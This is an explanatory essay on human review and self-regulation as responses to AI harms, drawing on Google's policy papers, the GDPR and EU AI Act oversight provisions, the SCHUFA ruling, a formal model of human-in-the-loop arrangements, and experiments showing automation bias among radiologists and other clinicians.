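# Human Review and Self-Regulation as Answers to AI Harms: Why Each Is Said to Fall Short

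## Where the claims come from

Two common answers to the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) are human review, in which a person checks what an AI system does, and self-regulation, in which the company behind the system sets its own limits. YouTube, Google's video site, relies on both. It writes its own rules about what people may post and uses AI software to look for videos that break them. When the software flags a video, a person on a review team checks it. Google's January 2019 white paper, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, explains that the company keeps people in this role because the software still makes many errors where the answer depends on context.

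The reviewers have a lot to check. Between July and September 2018, YouTube removed 7.8 million videos, and software flagged 81% of them first. That is about 6.3 million videos, or nearly 70,000 a day, not counting any that the reviewers checked and left up. Google adds that 74% of these removed videos had no views, which suggests the software works quickly. But it gives no figure for how often the reviewers overruled the software, so it is hard to know how much their checking achieved.

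Three claims about arrangements like this recur in debates over AI policy. One is that human review is overrated as a remedy, because reviewers often miss a system's mistakes and sometimes add their own. Another is that self-regulation is needed but not enough. The third is that people from outside engineering should help set the rules. Fox Business' *Google CEO touts AI as more 'profound' than electricity* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made this case on American television in April 2023, calling for "social scientists, ethicists, philosophers and so on". Google has put forward all three claims, which is a reason for some suspicion, since it would be subject to the resulting rules. But some critics of the industry also support them.

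### Who checks, and who makes the rules

Human oversight, often called "human in the loop," is any arrangement in which people supervise an AI system and can correct or stop it. YouTube's reviewers do one kind, case-by-case review, in which a person checks individual outputs or actions before or after they take effect.

The person who checks an AI's work may be a customer rather than an employee. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT that works as an AI agent, which pursues a goal through many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. In its announcement, the company promised users that "you're always in control", since the agent asks permission before consequential actions and the user can interrupt it at any point. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) objects that this promise casts the customer as the responsible party. It was published by Data & Society, a research institute that has observed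 people using such agents in a biology lab.

Self-regulation consists of rules that a company or an industry writes and enforces for itself, such as Google's AI Principles of 2018. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes a case in which the company gave up business because of them. In 2019 an internal committee at Google Cloud considered whether to build products that rate people's creditworthiness. It decided that, with the technology and data of the time, such a product could treat people unequally by gender or race. The committee reaffirmed the decision in mid-2020, another committee turned down many proposals for custom versions, and Google Cloud then paused all custom work on such products. No law required Google to do this or to keep the rest of its principles. They also ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge Google has since dropped, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation*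 (2025) notes.

A whole industry can regulate itself too. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) gives the example of the Partnership on AI, a consortium that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded to develop shared good practice. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives more recent examples, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023.

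Under co-regulation, industry writes or administers the rules, but a public authority supervises the industry and can enforce or overrule those rules. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the industry funds, regulates American stockbrokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. In June 2026, Google offered this system as one model for AI in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*.

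Under regulation by law, a legislature or government agency writes binding rules, and a public authority enforces them. For example, the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk.

Self-regulation, co-regulation and law differ in who decides what an AI system's owner must do, and any of them can require that a person oversee the system. OpenAI promised human oversight voluntarily, and American lawmakers increasingly want to require it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) calls the human in the loop the safeguard that is "quickly becoming the default answer" for AI in government, and finds it in both the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and new state legislation. Khan (2026) surveys this law in *Co-opting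 or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*. A company that says human review is overrated is therefore also arguing against making it a legal requirement.

### What Google wrote in 2019

In its January 2019 paper, Google wrote that self- and co-regulation had been "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use" and would remain sufficient in the "vast majority of instances", within the limits that existing laws and sector regulators set. In the closing section, which MeriTalk's *Google Calls for Flexible Government Regulations on AI* quotes, Google called these approaches "the most effective practical way" to deal with AI problems in most cases.

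Google asked governments and civil society for help, mostly guidance, in five areas: how well a system's decisions must be explained, how to judge fairness, safety, the division of work between people and machines, and legal liability. For safety certification, for example, it preferred that companies assess themselves, much as makers of electrical goods do for the CE mark in Europe. Regulators could ask for the documents and run their own checks later if concerns arose. Google made an exception for sectors such as medical devices.

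The paper's own historical examples fit poorly with this confidence. Google describes how the world responded to five earlier technologies. One response was self-regulation, when genetic engineers meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to voluntary limits on their experiments. In the other four cases (embryo research, nuclear technology, the toxic industrial chemicals called PCBs, and space exploration), governments responded with restrictions, bans or treaties. Google reasonably says that no earlier technology compares directly with AI, but that also means the comparison lends little support to self-regulation.

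In the paper, Google wrote that many people want a human in the loop as a fail-safe, but that "in many instances this is a fallacy". The first reason it gave is volume. A company can seldom afford to have a person check every output, so it sends reviewers only those to which the system assigns a low probability of being right. If the cut-off is 80%, a wrong answer rated at 60% goes to a reviewer, but reviewers can't catch one rated at 97% because they never see it.

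Google's other reason is psychological. People who work for a long time with a system that rarely errs stop questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias. Time pressure makes this worse, as does any penalty for raising a false alarm, such as an hour of paperwork or harm to the reviewer's reputation. Google thought a company could reduce the problem by hiding the system's answer until the reviewer has reached one independently, setting reviewers a quota of outputs to query, or paying them for the errors they find. Each of these takes careful planning and slows the work down.

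Google still saw a role for human involvement. It suggested that governments might identify "red-line areas" where a person must take part, and proposed legal judgments of criminality and certain life-altering medical decisions as two of them. It also outlined a scale of what an operator might know and be able to do. At the bottom, the operator can see the system's inputs and outputs but has no control. Further up, the operator has expert training and can refuse to use an output. At the top, the operator can investigate individual cases and set limits on what the system may do. A rule that requires only "a human in the loop" could be satisfied at any point on that scale.

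Google appears to treat human override as one safeguard among several in its own data centres. An AI system controls the cooling there, and Google lists eight safety mechanisms for it. One lets a person override the system at any time. The others are technical, such as checking each action before the system carries it out and switching automatically to a neutral state if the system breaks a safety limit.

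### "Vital", but "not enough"

Google's next general statement, *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020), took the same position in milder terms. Google wrote that human intervention could increase accountability or introduce errors, "depending on the context", and that policymakers should explore self- and co-regulation, possibly with some government oversight.

The change of tone on self-regulation comes in Google's undated *Recommendations for Regulating AI*. Google must have written it after January 2019, because it cites the white paper. It was public by 17 April 2023, when a post by the software company Weights & Biases, *Google's New AI Regulation Recommendations*, described it as newly released. Tech Newsday's *Google CEO warns of AI impact on every product and industry* mentioned it the same month. Parts of it may well be older. It calls Google's Celebrity Recognition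 tool "new", though the company's progress report for 2021 already lists the tool as released, and it doesn't discuss chatbots, the main topic of debate in April 2023.

On the first page, Google writes that "while self-regulation is vital, it is not enough", and that governments, academia and civil society must help to set boundaries, "including in the form of regulation". This is less of a reversal of the 2019 paper's "vast majority of instances" than it appears, because that paper had already asked governments to contribute and the regulation Google now recommends is light. Google says existing sector regulators should take the lead. It wants the organisation that uses an AI system to assess the risks, because that organisation knows the intended use, and to be the only one responsible for disclosing information about the system. A supplier of general-purpose components, such as Google,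 would have only one disclosure duty, which is to make sure that its terms of sale do not prevent the buyer from meeting those obligations. Google also recommends that independent auditors examine a company's procedures. Weights & Biases, under the heading "Player Playing Referee?", pointed out that such principles might serve Google's business, and advised policymakers to seek other views.

Google has continued to support a mix of industry standards and government policy. When it introduced *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* in May 2023, it called company practices, industry standards and government policy all essential. As of November 2026, it supports "clear industry-driven technical standards" and a "pro-innovation policy agenda" on its policy page, *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*.

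### The twelfth recommendation

In the last of its twelve recommendations, Google tells regulators to "be wary of over-reliance on human oversight as a solution to AI issues". It gives four reasons. Human review slows a system down. It reduces privacy because more people see sensitive data. It can make results less accurate if the reviewers lack expertise or are more biased than the system. And it can put people in danger by delaying an automatic safety override. An emergency brake that waited for someone's approval would be an extreme example. In its advice on risk assessment, Google adds that the human overseer may be tired or drunk, or the task may need more speed and precision than a person has.

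Review causes delay and loses privacy even when the reviewer does the job perfectly. Lack of expertise comes from how an organisation picks and trains its reviewers, and it can be fixed. The blocked safety override is the only case where review has no place at all. Oddly, the twelfth recommendation leaves out Google's two best arguments from 2019, which were about review failing to catch mistakes: confident errors never reach a reviewer, and reviewers drift into automation bias. The reasons Google kept are mostly about review getting in the way, and it cites no study for any of them.

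Google argues against a general mandate for human review but leaves plenty of room for review case by case. It thinks a person's check before anyone acts on the output may make sense for critical medical diagnoses that are not urgent. Where a system is too complex to explain fully, Google says human review of certain cases can serve as a substitute safeguard. It also says people should choose the tests a system must pass and decide whether it is good enough to enter or stay in use. Where people can appeal to a human reviewer, Google asks for reasonable time limits and for reviewers who are thoroughly trained and deeply understand what the system can and cannot do. It grants that people and machines together may do better than either alone in many contexts.

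### The same doubt from critics of industry

Ben Green, a researcher with ties to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, had reached a similar premise from the opposite direction. Their article, *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, appeared in the online magazine *Slate* in June 2021. AI Now Institute (2021) summarises it as a challenge to the "global convergence" on policies that require human oversight. Green also surveyed these policies separately. Green and Kak (2021) see something circular in them, since institutions adopt algorithms on the promise that the technology will make up for human deficiencies, and then ask humans to oversee the algorithms.

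Google expects trained and knowledgeable reviewers to help, but in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center reproduces, Green and Kak warn policymakers and companies against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as "an antidote to algorithmic harms".

People who agree that reviewers often cannot do what the rule relies on them to do can still support quite different policies. Google infers that regulators should require review less often. But if a human check made a risky system acceptable, and the check does not work, one can just as well infer that the system needs stricter conditions or that nobody should use it. The choice depends on what the system is compared with. Google compares it with the people who do the job now. It recommends "parity" between AI and other methods, and argues that if an imperfect system does better than current practice at a life-saving task, it may be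 irresponsible not to use it. On that view, human weakness is a reason to use the system. For Green and Kak, it is a reason to distrust the safeguard, and a system without a working safeguard still has to be justified.

If a city wanted to use software to score welfare applications, under Google's test the software should be at least as accurate and fair as the caseworkers who decide now. The city would not need to add a human reviewer who would only slow decisions or make them worse. Under the stricter reading, the city would first have to show that it should be using software to score applicants at all. If it planned to rely on a reviewer, it would also need to produce evidence that the reviewer catches the software's errors.

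## What counts as human oversight

A city that promises human oversight of its welfare software could mean at least four things. A caseworker might approve each decision before it takes effect. A supervisor might let the software decide, watch the results and step in when something looks wrong. An official might hear appeals from people the software has turned down. Or the city council might exercise institutional oversight by deciding whether software should score applicants at all.

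Each of these people can catch different mistakes. The caseworker can stop an error before it costs anyone money, but sees one file at a time and would probably not notice that the software refuses one ethnic group more often than another. The supervisor can see that pattern in the totals, but only after some applicants have been wrongly refused. The appeals official hears only from people who complain, and nobody complains about a payment they should not have received. The council can reject the software or attach conditions to it, but it won't notice that a payslip is missing from one family's file.

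Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make similar distinctions for a hospital. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing real-time oversight. A designer who monitors the system's accuracy over many scans, and retrains it when accuracy slips, is doing systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining is doing compliance oversight. They define oversight as deliberate, so the hospital has to assign and train someone for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the chance and severity of harm. By that test, a radiologist who reads every report but never prevents a mistake is not providing effective oversight.

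### Forty-one policies and three loopholes

Most legal rules on human oversight are about the caseworker and the appeals official. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of software in government. They are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal courts and in the child welfare service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgment at the moment the software produces a particular decision.

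Twenty of the 41 policies, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. Many are modeled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kenya, South Africa, Argentina and Mauritius also prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the people affected some protections. Read literally, these laws restrict only decisions with no human involvement, so an agency has a reason to hire a clerk to click "confirm" on each one. In criminal courts and child welfare, an official usually makes the final decision already, so the restrictions don't apply. Twelve of the laws also let people request human review after a decision. Green objects that this leaves it to people already harmed by the decision to seek review, and they may not know they have that right.

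Another fourteen documents stress that officials keep their discretion. The Allegheny County tool estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, which helps staff choose which reports of neglect to investigate. When critics worried that the score would determine these choices, the county replied that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". It also said it expected few unintended harms, partly because its workers were willing to use that discretion. Green objects that if a score is too unreliable to act on without frequent corrections, the agency should improve it or drop it rather than rely on staff to overrule it. All ten of the documents on risk scores are in this group, so its size partly reflects which documents Green chose to review.

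Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required judges to use their own discretion as well, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here. If a score isn't allowed to change any sentence, it is pointless, and if it is allowed to, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion. This is perhaps too neat, because appeal courts often uphold a result when a disputed factor made no difference in that case, without ruling that the factor must never make a difference. But Green is right that the court was worried about the quality of the scores, and that requiring judges to use discretion did not improve it.

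The remaining seven documents require human input to be "meaningful". A 2020 Washington State law, for example, allows agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". None of the seven defines the word precisely. Green draws three elements from them: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the system's answer. The list is sensible, but it gives an inspector no way to tell whether a particular office meets it.

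European and British regulators have suggested checking how often reviewers disagree with the system. If reviewers nearly always accept its answers, regulators may treat the decisions as solely automated. The rate of disagreement is a poor measure by itself, because a reviewer could look diligent by overturning a tenth of decisions at random, or look like a rubber stamp by correctly accepting 99 of every 100 answers from a very accurate system. To tell good review from bad, a regulator would need to know which of the system's answers were wrong.

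### Article 22 and the credit score

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Human involvement before a decision may therefore keep it outside Article 22, while human review afterwards is part of the remedy.

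The central question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, was how much the first reviewer has to do. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. The company told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

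If the court had accepted that argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask about how the score was reached. The lender would have counted as the sole decision-maker, but only SCHUFA knew how it had reached the score. The German court that referred the case pointed to this gap.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice held that the credit agency SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. The law firm TLT notes that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

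SCHUFA narrows the loophole that Green had described the year before, because the presence of a bank employee does not by itself take the score outside Article 22. The test is whether the bank draws strongly on the score. That is clear when a lender refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, but harder to judge when it refuses 60% of them.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendments would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states have since agreed on a negotiating position on the final text, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026. The existing article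 remains in force during the negotiations.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. In 2020 the British data protection regulator advised that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a person has "rubber-stamped" it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since made a similar test law, treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. American rules vary by state. Besides Washington's law on facial recognition, Spatola points to new frameworks for AI in government in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana that include duties of human review.

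### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR mostly regulates the organisation that makes a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts earlier, with the company that builds the system. A high-risk system, such as one for hiring, credit assessment or policing, must have a design that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

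- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires that people be enabled to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check the system. A manufacturer might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. The Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and to support them. Its list of five abilities sets no minimum time per case.

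For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not bind anyone yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing the rules for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general start date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their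 own safety laws.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act, so the standards will do much to settle what "effectively overseen" means in practice. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that companies must find a person with the right competence, training and authority, but nobody tells them how or who that person is.

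### Four conditions and three reviewers

Meaningful human oversight is review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different decision from the software's. A welfare reviewer, for example, needs to know the benefit rules and the software's usual mistakes, see the applicant's evidence, have enough time to read it before the decision takes effect, and be able to change the outcome. A review that fails any one of these conditions is not meaningful oversight, even if it meets the other three.

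Other lists put more weight on the reviewer's character. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use one by Sterz and colleagues, who say that an effective overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the power to intervene, the self-control to act on their own judgment, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Time and information are only implicit in that list, but unlike the other one, it recognizes that a reviewer may have everything needed to reach a different decision and still not do so, out of indifference or fear.

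Suppose the city gives a reviewer 1,000 applications to check in an eight-hour shift. She is well trained, has every document on her screen and is free to overrule the software, but she has only about 29 seconds for each application. She can catch a missing signature or an absurd date of birth, but she cannot compare a year of bank statements with what the applicant declared. She will approve most cases, because approval is the only decision she can give without reading the file. Better training or screen design would make little difference. The city could instead reduce her caseload, perhaps by having her check a random 50 applications a day properly. That would give her more than nine minutes for each and give the city an estimate of the error rate, but the other 950 would go unchecked.

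Time can run out even faster for someone whose job is to watch and step in. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues describe the timing from the official accident report. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but classified her as another vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down for roughly six seconds and might well have seen the pedestrian otherwise. But the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without her having to do anything. She had full authority over the brake and the wheel, but when the warning came it was almost too late to use it.

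Suppose a second reviewer has plenty of time and may overrule the software, but must explain each override in writing and get a manager to approve it. Allegheny County has a rule like this. Overriding the software then takes much more work than agreeing with it, which takes one click. If the manager can refuse, the final authority belongs to the manager, who may never have opened the file. The reviewer also needs self-control, because they have to be willing to bother the manager several times a week.

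The manager's requirement has some merit, though. If reviewers often overrule a system when it is right, having to write down a reason may stop some hasty overrides, and Green lists the practice among those that researchers should test. But it burdens only reviewers who disagree with the system. A city that wanted careful decisions, rather than just fewer overrides, could also ask for written reasons in a random sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed.

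The third reviewer has time and is free to decide, but sees only a summary written by the software. Suppose the software misreads a one-off insurance payment as wages and recommends refusing the application because of undeclared income. The summary will mention undeclared wages, so the reviewer will find that the recommendation follows from it. More time with the summary or legal training would not help her find the error. The bank in the SCHUFA case had much the same problem, since it received a score without the factors behind it. The third reviewer needs the original documents and time to read them, and she may then run short of time, as the first reviewer does.

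On a literal reading, all three reviewers would satisfy a law against "solely" automated decisions. A requirement of "meaningful" review should exclude the reviewer with 29 seconds and the one with only the summary, but it might or might not exclude the one with the manager.

### One label, three kinds of power

Reviewers can also differ in how much their answer can affect the outcome, however well they do the job. Chiodo and colleagues describe this using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can work out in principle. An oracle machine is a step-by-step program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. In their model, the AI system is the program and the human is the oracle.

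They then ask how many of the program's questions are real. A question is real if the program can take different paths depending on the answer, and if those paths do not all lead to the same set of possible results. "Shall I go on?" is not a real question if the only alternative is to stop without a result. Counting the real questions gives three types of arrangement:

- In trivial monitoring there are none. The person can let the program finish or halt it, and the input alone determines any result it gives. Mathematicians would say that the program computes a total function.
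- In endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns a whole problem into a single question.
- In involved interaction there are several, with no fixed limit, and the program does more work after each answer. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner in a car. It could show the driver one route to accept or reject (trivial monitoring) or several routes to choose from (endpoint action). Or the driver and planner could work out the trip together, starting with where and when to go and ending with the number of stops (involved interaction). A company could truthfully describe all three as having a human in the loop, and could say each time that the driver has the final say.

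A welfare office could apply the same label just as loosely to three different arrangements. Its software might draft a refusal that the caseworker can only release or hold back. It might offer her several possible awards to choose from. Or it might ask her along the way whether a payment was a gift, whether the applicant's hours are seasonal and which of two addresses is current, and recalculate after each answer. The third arrangement could reveal the insurance payment that the reviewer with the summary missed, but only if the software asked about it.

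The categories describe what is possible in principle, which people can't always do in practice. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a system could in theory replace 20 yes-or-no questions about a route with one question at the end that lists every combination of answers. The list would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. Choosing from it would mathematically count as an endpoint action, but no driver could do it, while most could answer the 20 questions.

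Chiodo and colleagues read Article 22 of the GDPR as generally prohibiting trivial monitoring for decisions with serious effects, and they take "meaningful" oversight to currently amount to endpoint action. The SCHUFA case fits this reading quite well. The lender formally had a real choice at the end, because it could lend to someone with a poor score, but it almost always followed the score. Chiodo and colleagues think the court treated the arrangement as trivial monitoring for that reason.

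"Trivial" is an unfortunate word for the power to stop a machine, which can be crucial for safety, as the paper acknowledges. The model does not count a halt because it produces no result, but sometimes no result is what the person affected wants. A caseworker who blocks a wrongful cut to someone's benefits has done everything that person needed. A stop button is much less useful when the harm comes from something the system fails to do. If software overlooks bleeding in a brain scan, the radiologist has nothing to halt.

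Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, because each real question reveals something about what the software is doing and gives the person a chance to correct it. But they acknowledge that after a long exchange, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. A single decision at the end makes the person's role easier to trace but leaves the software's reasoning hidden. Long exchanges also tire people, and a series of small questions can look like close supervision while barely affecting the outcome. They base their preference on theory, supported by their experience advising start-ups on ethics, and did not run a trial of which arrangement catches the most errors.

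## Does human review reduce errors?

Whether a reviewer improves a system's results depends on three rates. The error rate, e, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The correction rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right. The false override rate, f, is the share of the system's right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer added:

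Error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the error rate only if d/f exceeds (1 − e)/e, the number of right outputs for every wrong one. If a system gives nine right outputs for every wrong one, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs (d = 50%) and makes one in 20 of the right outputs wrong (f = 5%). The table shows the results when she reviews 1,000 outputs from each of three systems.

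| System's error rate | Wrong outputs | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 150 | 35 | 18.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 9.5% |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 5.9% |

The reviewer performs equally well in every row. But the best system, which is wrong 2% of the time, gives her so few errors to catch and so many right answers to change to wrong ones that her review nearly triples its error rate. Her review leaves the error rate unchanged when a system is wrong about 9% of the time. To improve the 2% system while still catching half its errors, she could spoil no more than about one right answer in 100. For a system that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, the limit would be one in 2,000.

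The reviewer's correction rate would probably fall too, because developers tend to fix the obvious mistakes first and the remaining ones are harder to see. An organisation can make her review more likely to reduce errors by sending her only the outputs it has reason to doubt, as Google does with low-confidence ones, since the error rate is higher among those outputs.

The formula also counts every error as equally bad, which is often wrong. Suppose the software clears 1,000 brain scans as normal, but 20 of them show bleeding. The reviewer catches 10 of the 20 and sends 49 healthy patients for a second scan. Total errors rise from 20 to 59, but most hospitals would accept 49 unnecessary scans to find 10 bleeds. Review is worthwhile here if missing a bleed is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Now suppose the software has raised 1,000 alarms, of which 980 are right. The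 same reviewer spares 10 healthy patients a second scan but dismisses 49 real bleeds. The value of review therefore depends heavily on which kind of mistake the reviewer tends to add, and a single accuracy figure does not show this.

### Wrong advice and missing alarms

Seeing the system's answer can change how often a reviewer corrects errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces in clinicians. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

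In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for errors of commission. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a grade for each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

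The table gives the share of images each group graded correctly. The group sizes come from a press release by the publisher, RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column applies the formula to these results, using a 30% error rate for the suggestions (12 of 40).

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Error rate after review |
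|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Only the five most experienced radiologists would have improved on a system that was wrong 30% of the time, and only by about one percentage point. One reason is the false override rate, which was near 20% in every group. Some of these overrides are probably ordinary disagreement, since two competent radiologists may grade the same image one step apart.

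In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures to a clinic. The AI was simulated, it erred far more often than products in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the grades. A better system would give the radiologists fewer wrong suggestions to follow, but by the formula they would also find it harder to improve on the system's results.

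Doctors also follow wrong advice from chatbots. In a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions. The other received suggestions with clinically significant errors planted in three of the six cases, and it scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

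Incorrect advice may mislead reviewers about as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the software with a confident colleague might not help much, though a colleague's mistakes would reach fewer patients.

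Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no bad advice to review. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study of these errors, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, with 10 mammography readers and 60 cases. The readers first worked without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial product that marked suspicious areas. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when they saw the AI's unmarked images.

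This large drop, on the same images, suggests that testing reviewers without the AI can badly overstate how many of its errors they'll catch. The eye tracking explains only a little of the drop. On the missed cancers, readers' gaze settled slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). They were still looking at the images, but perhaps they took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

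The same readers became better at dismissing false alarms, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Where the AI had marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% when reading alone, though both rates are poor. A mark on an image is easy to check because the reader can look at that spot and decide. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI helps more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. No study in that review tested the idea directly.

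### When the system breaks

The mammography experiments mixed right and wrong suggestions. In practice, a system may work well for months and then fail after a software update or a change in the patients it is used on, and a hospital may be counting on its doctors to notice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice such a failure.

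The trial had 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They listened to recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in testing. The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers made the advice correct 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

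The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly across the blocks. So accuracy fell because the advice led people away from answers they could reach without it, not because the recordings became harder.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, although the system was by then wrong every time. Participants' confidence in their own answers also fell. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

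In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants who had its advice were right only 81% of the time. They must therefore have rejected correct advice in at least 9% of cases, so their review made the results worse while the AI was working well. Participants did correct some of the AI's errors when it was failing, but they still did worse than they would have done alone.

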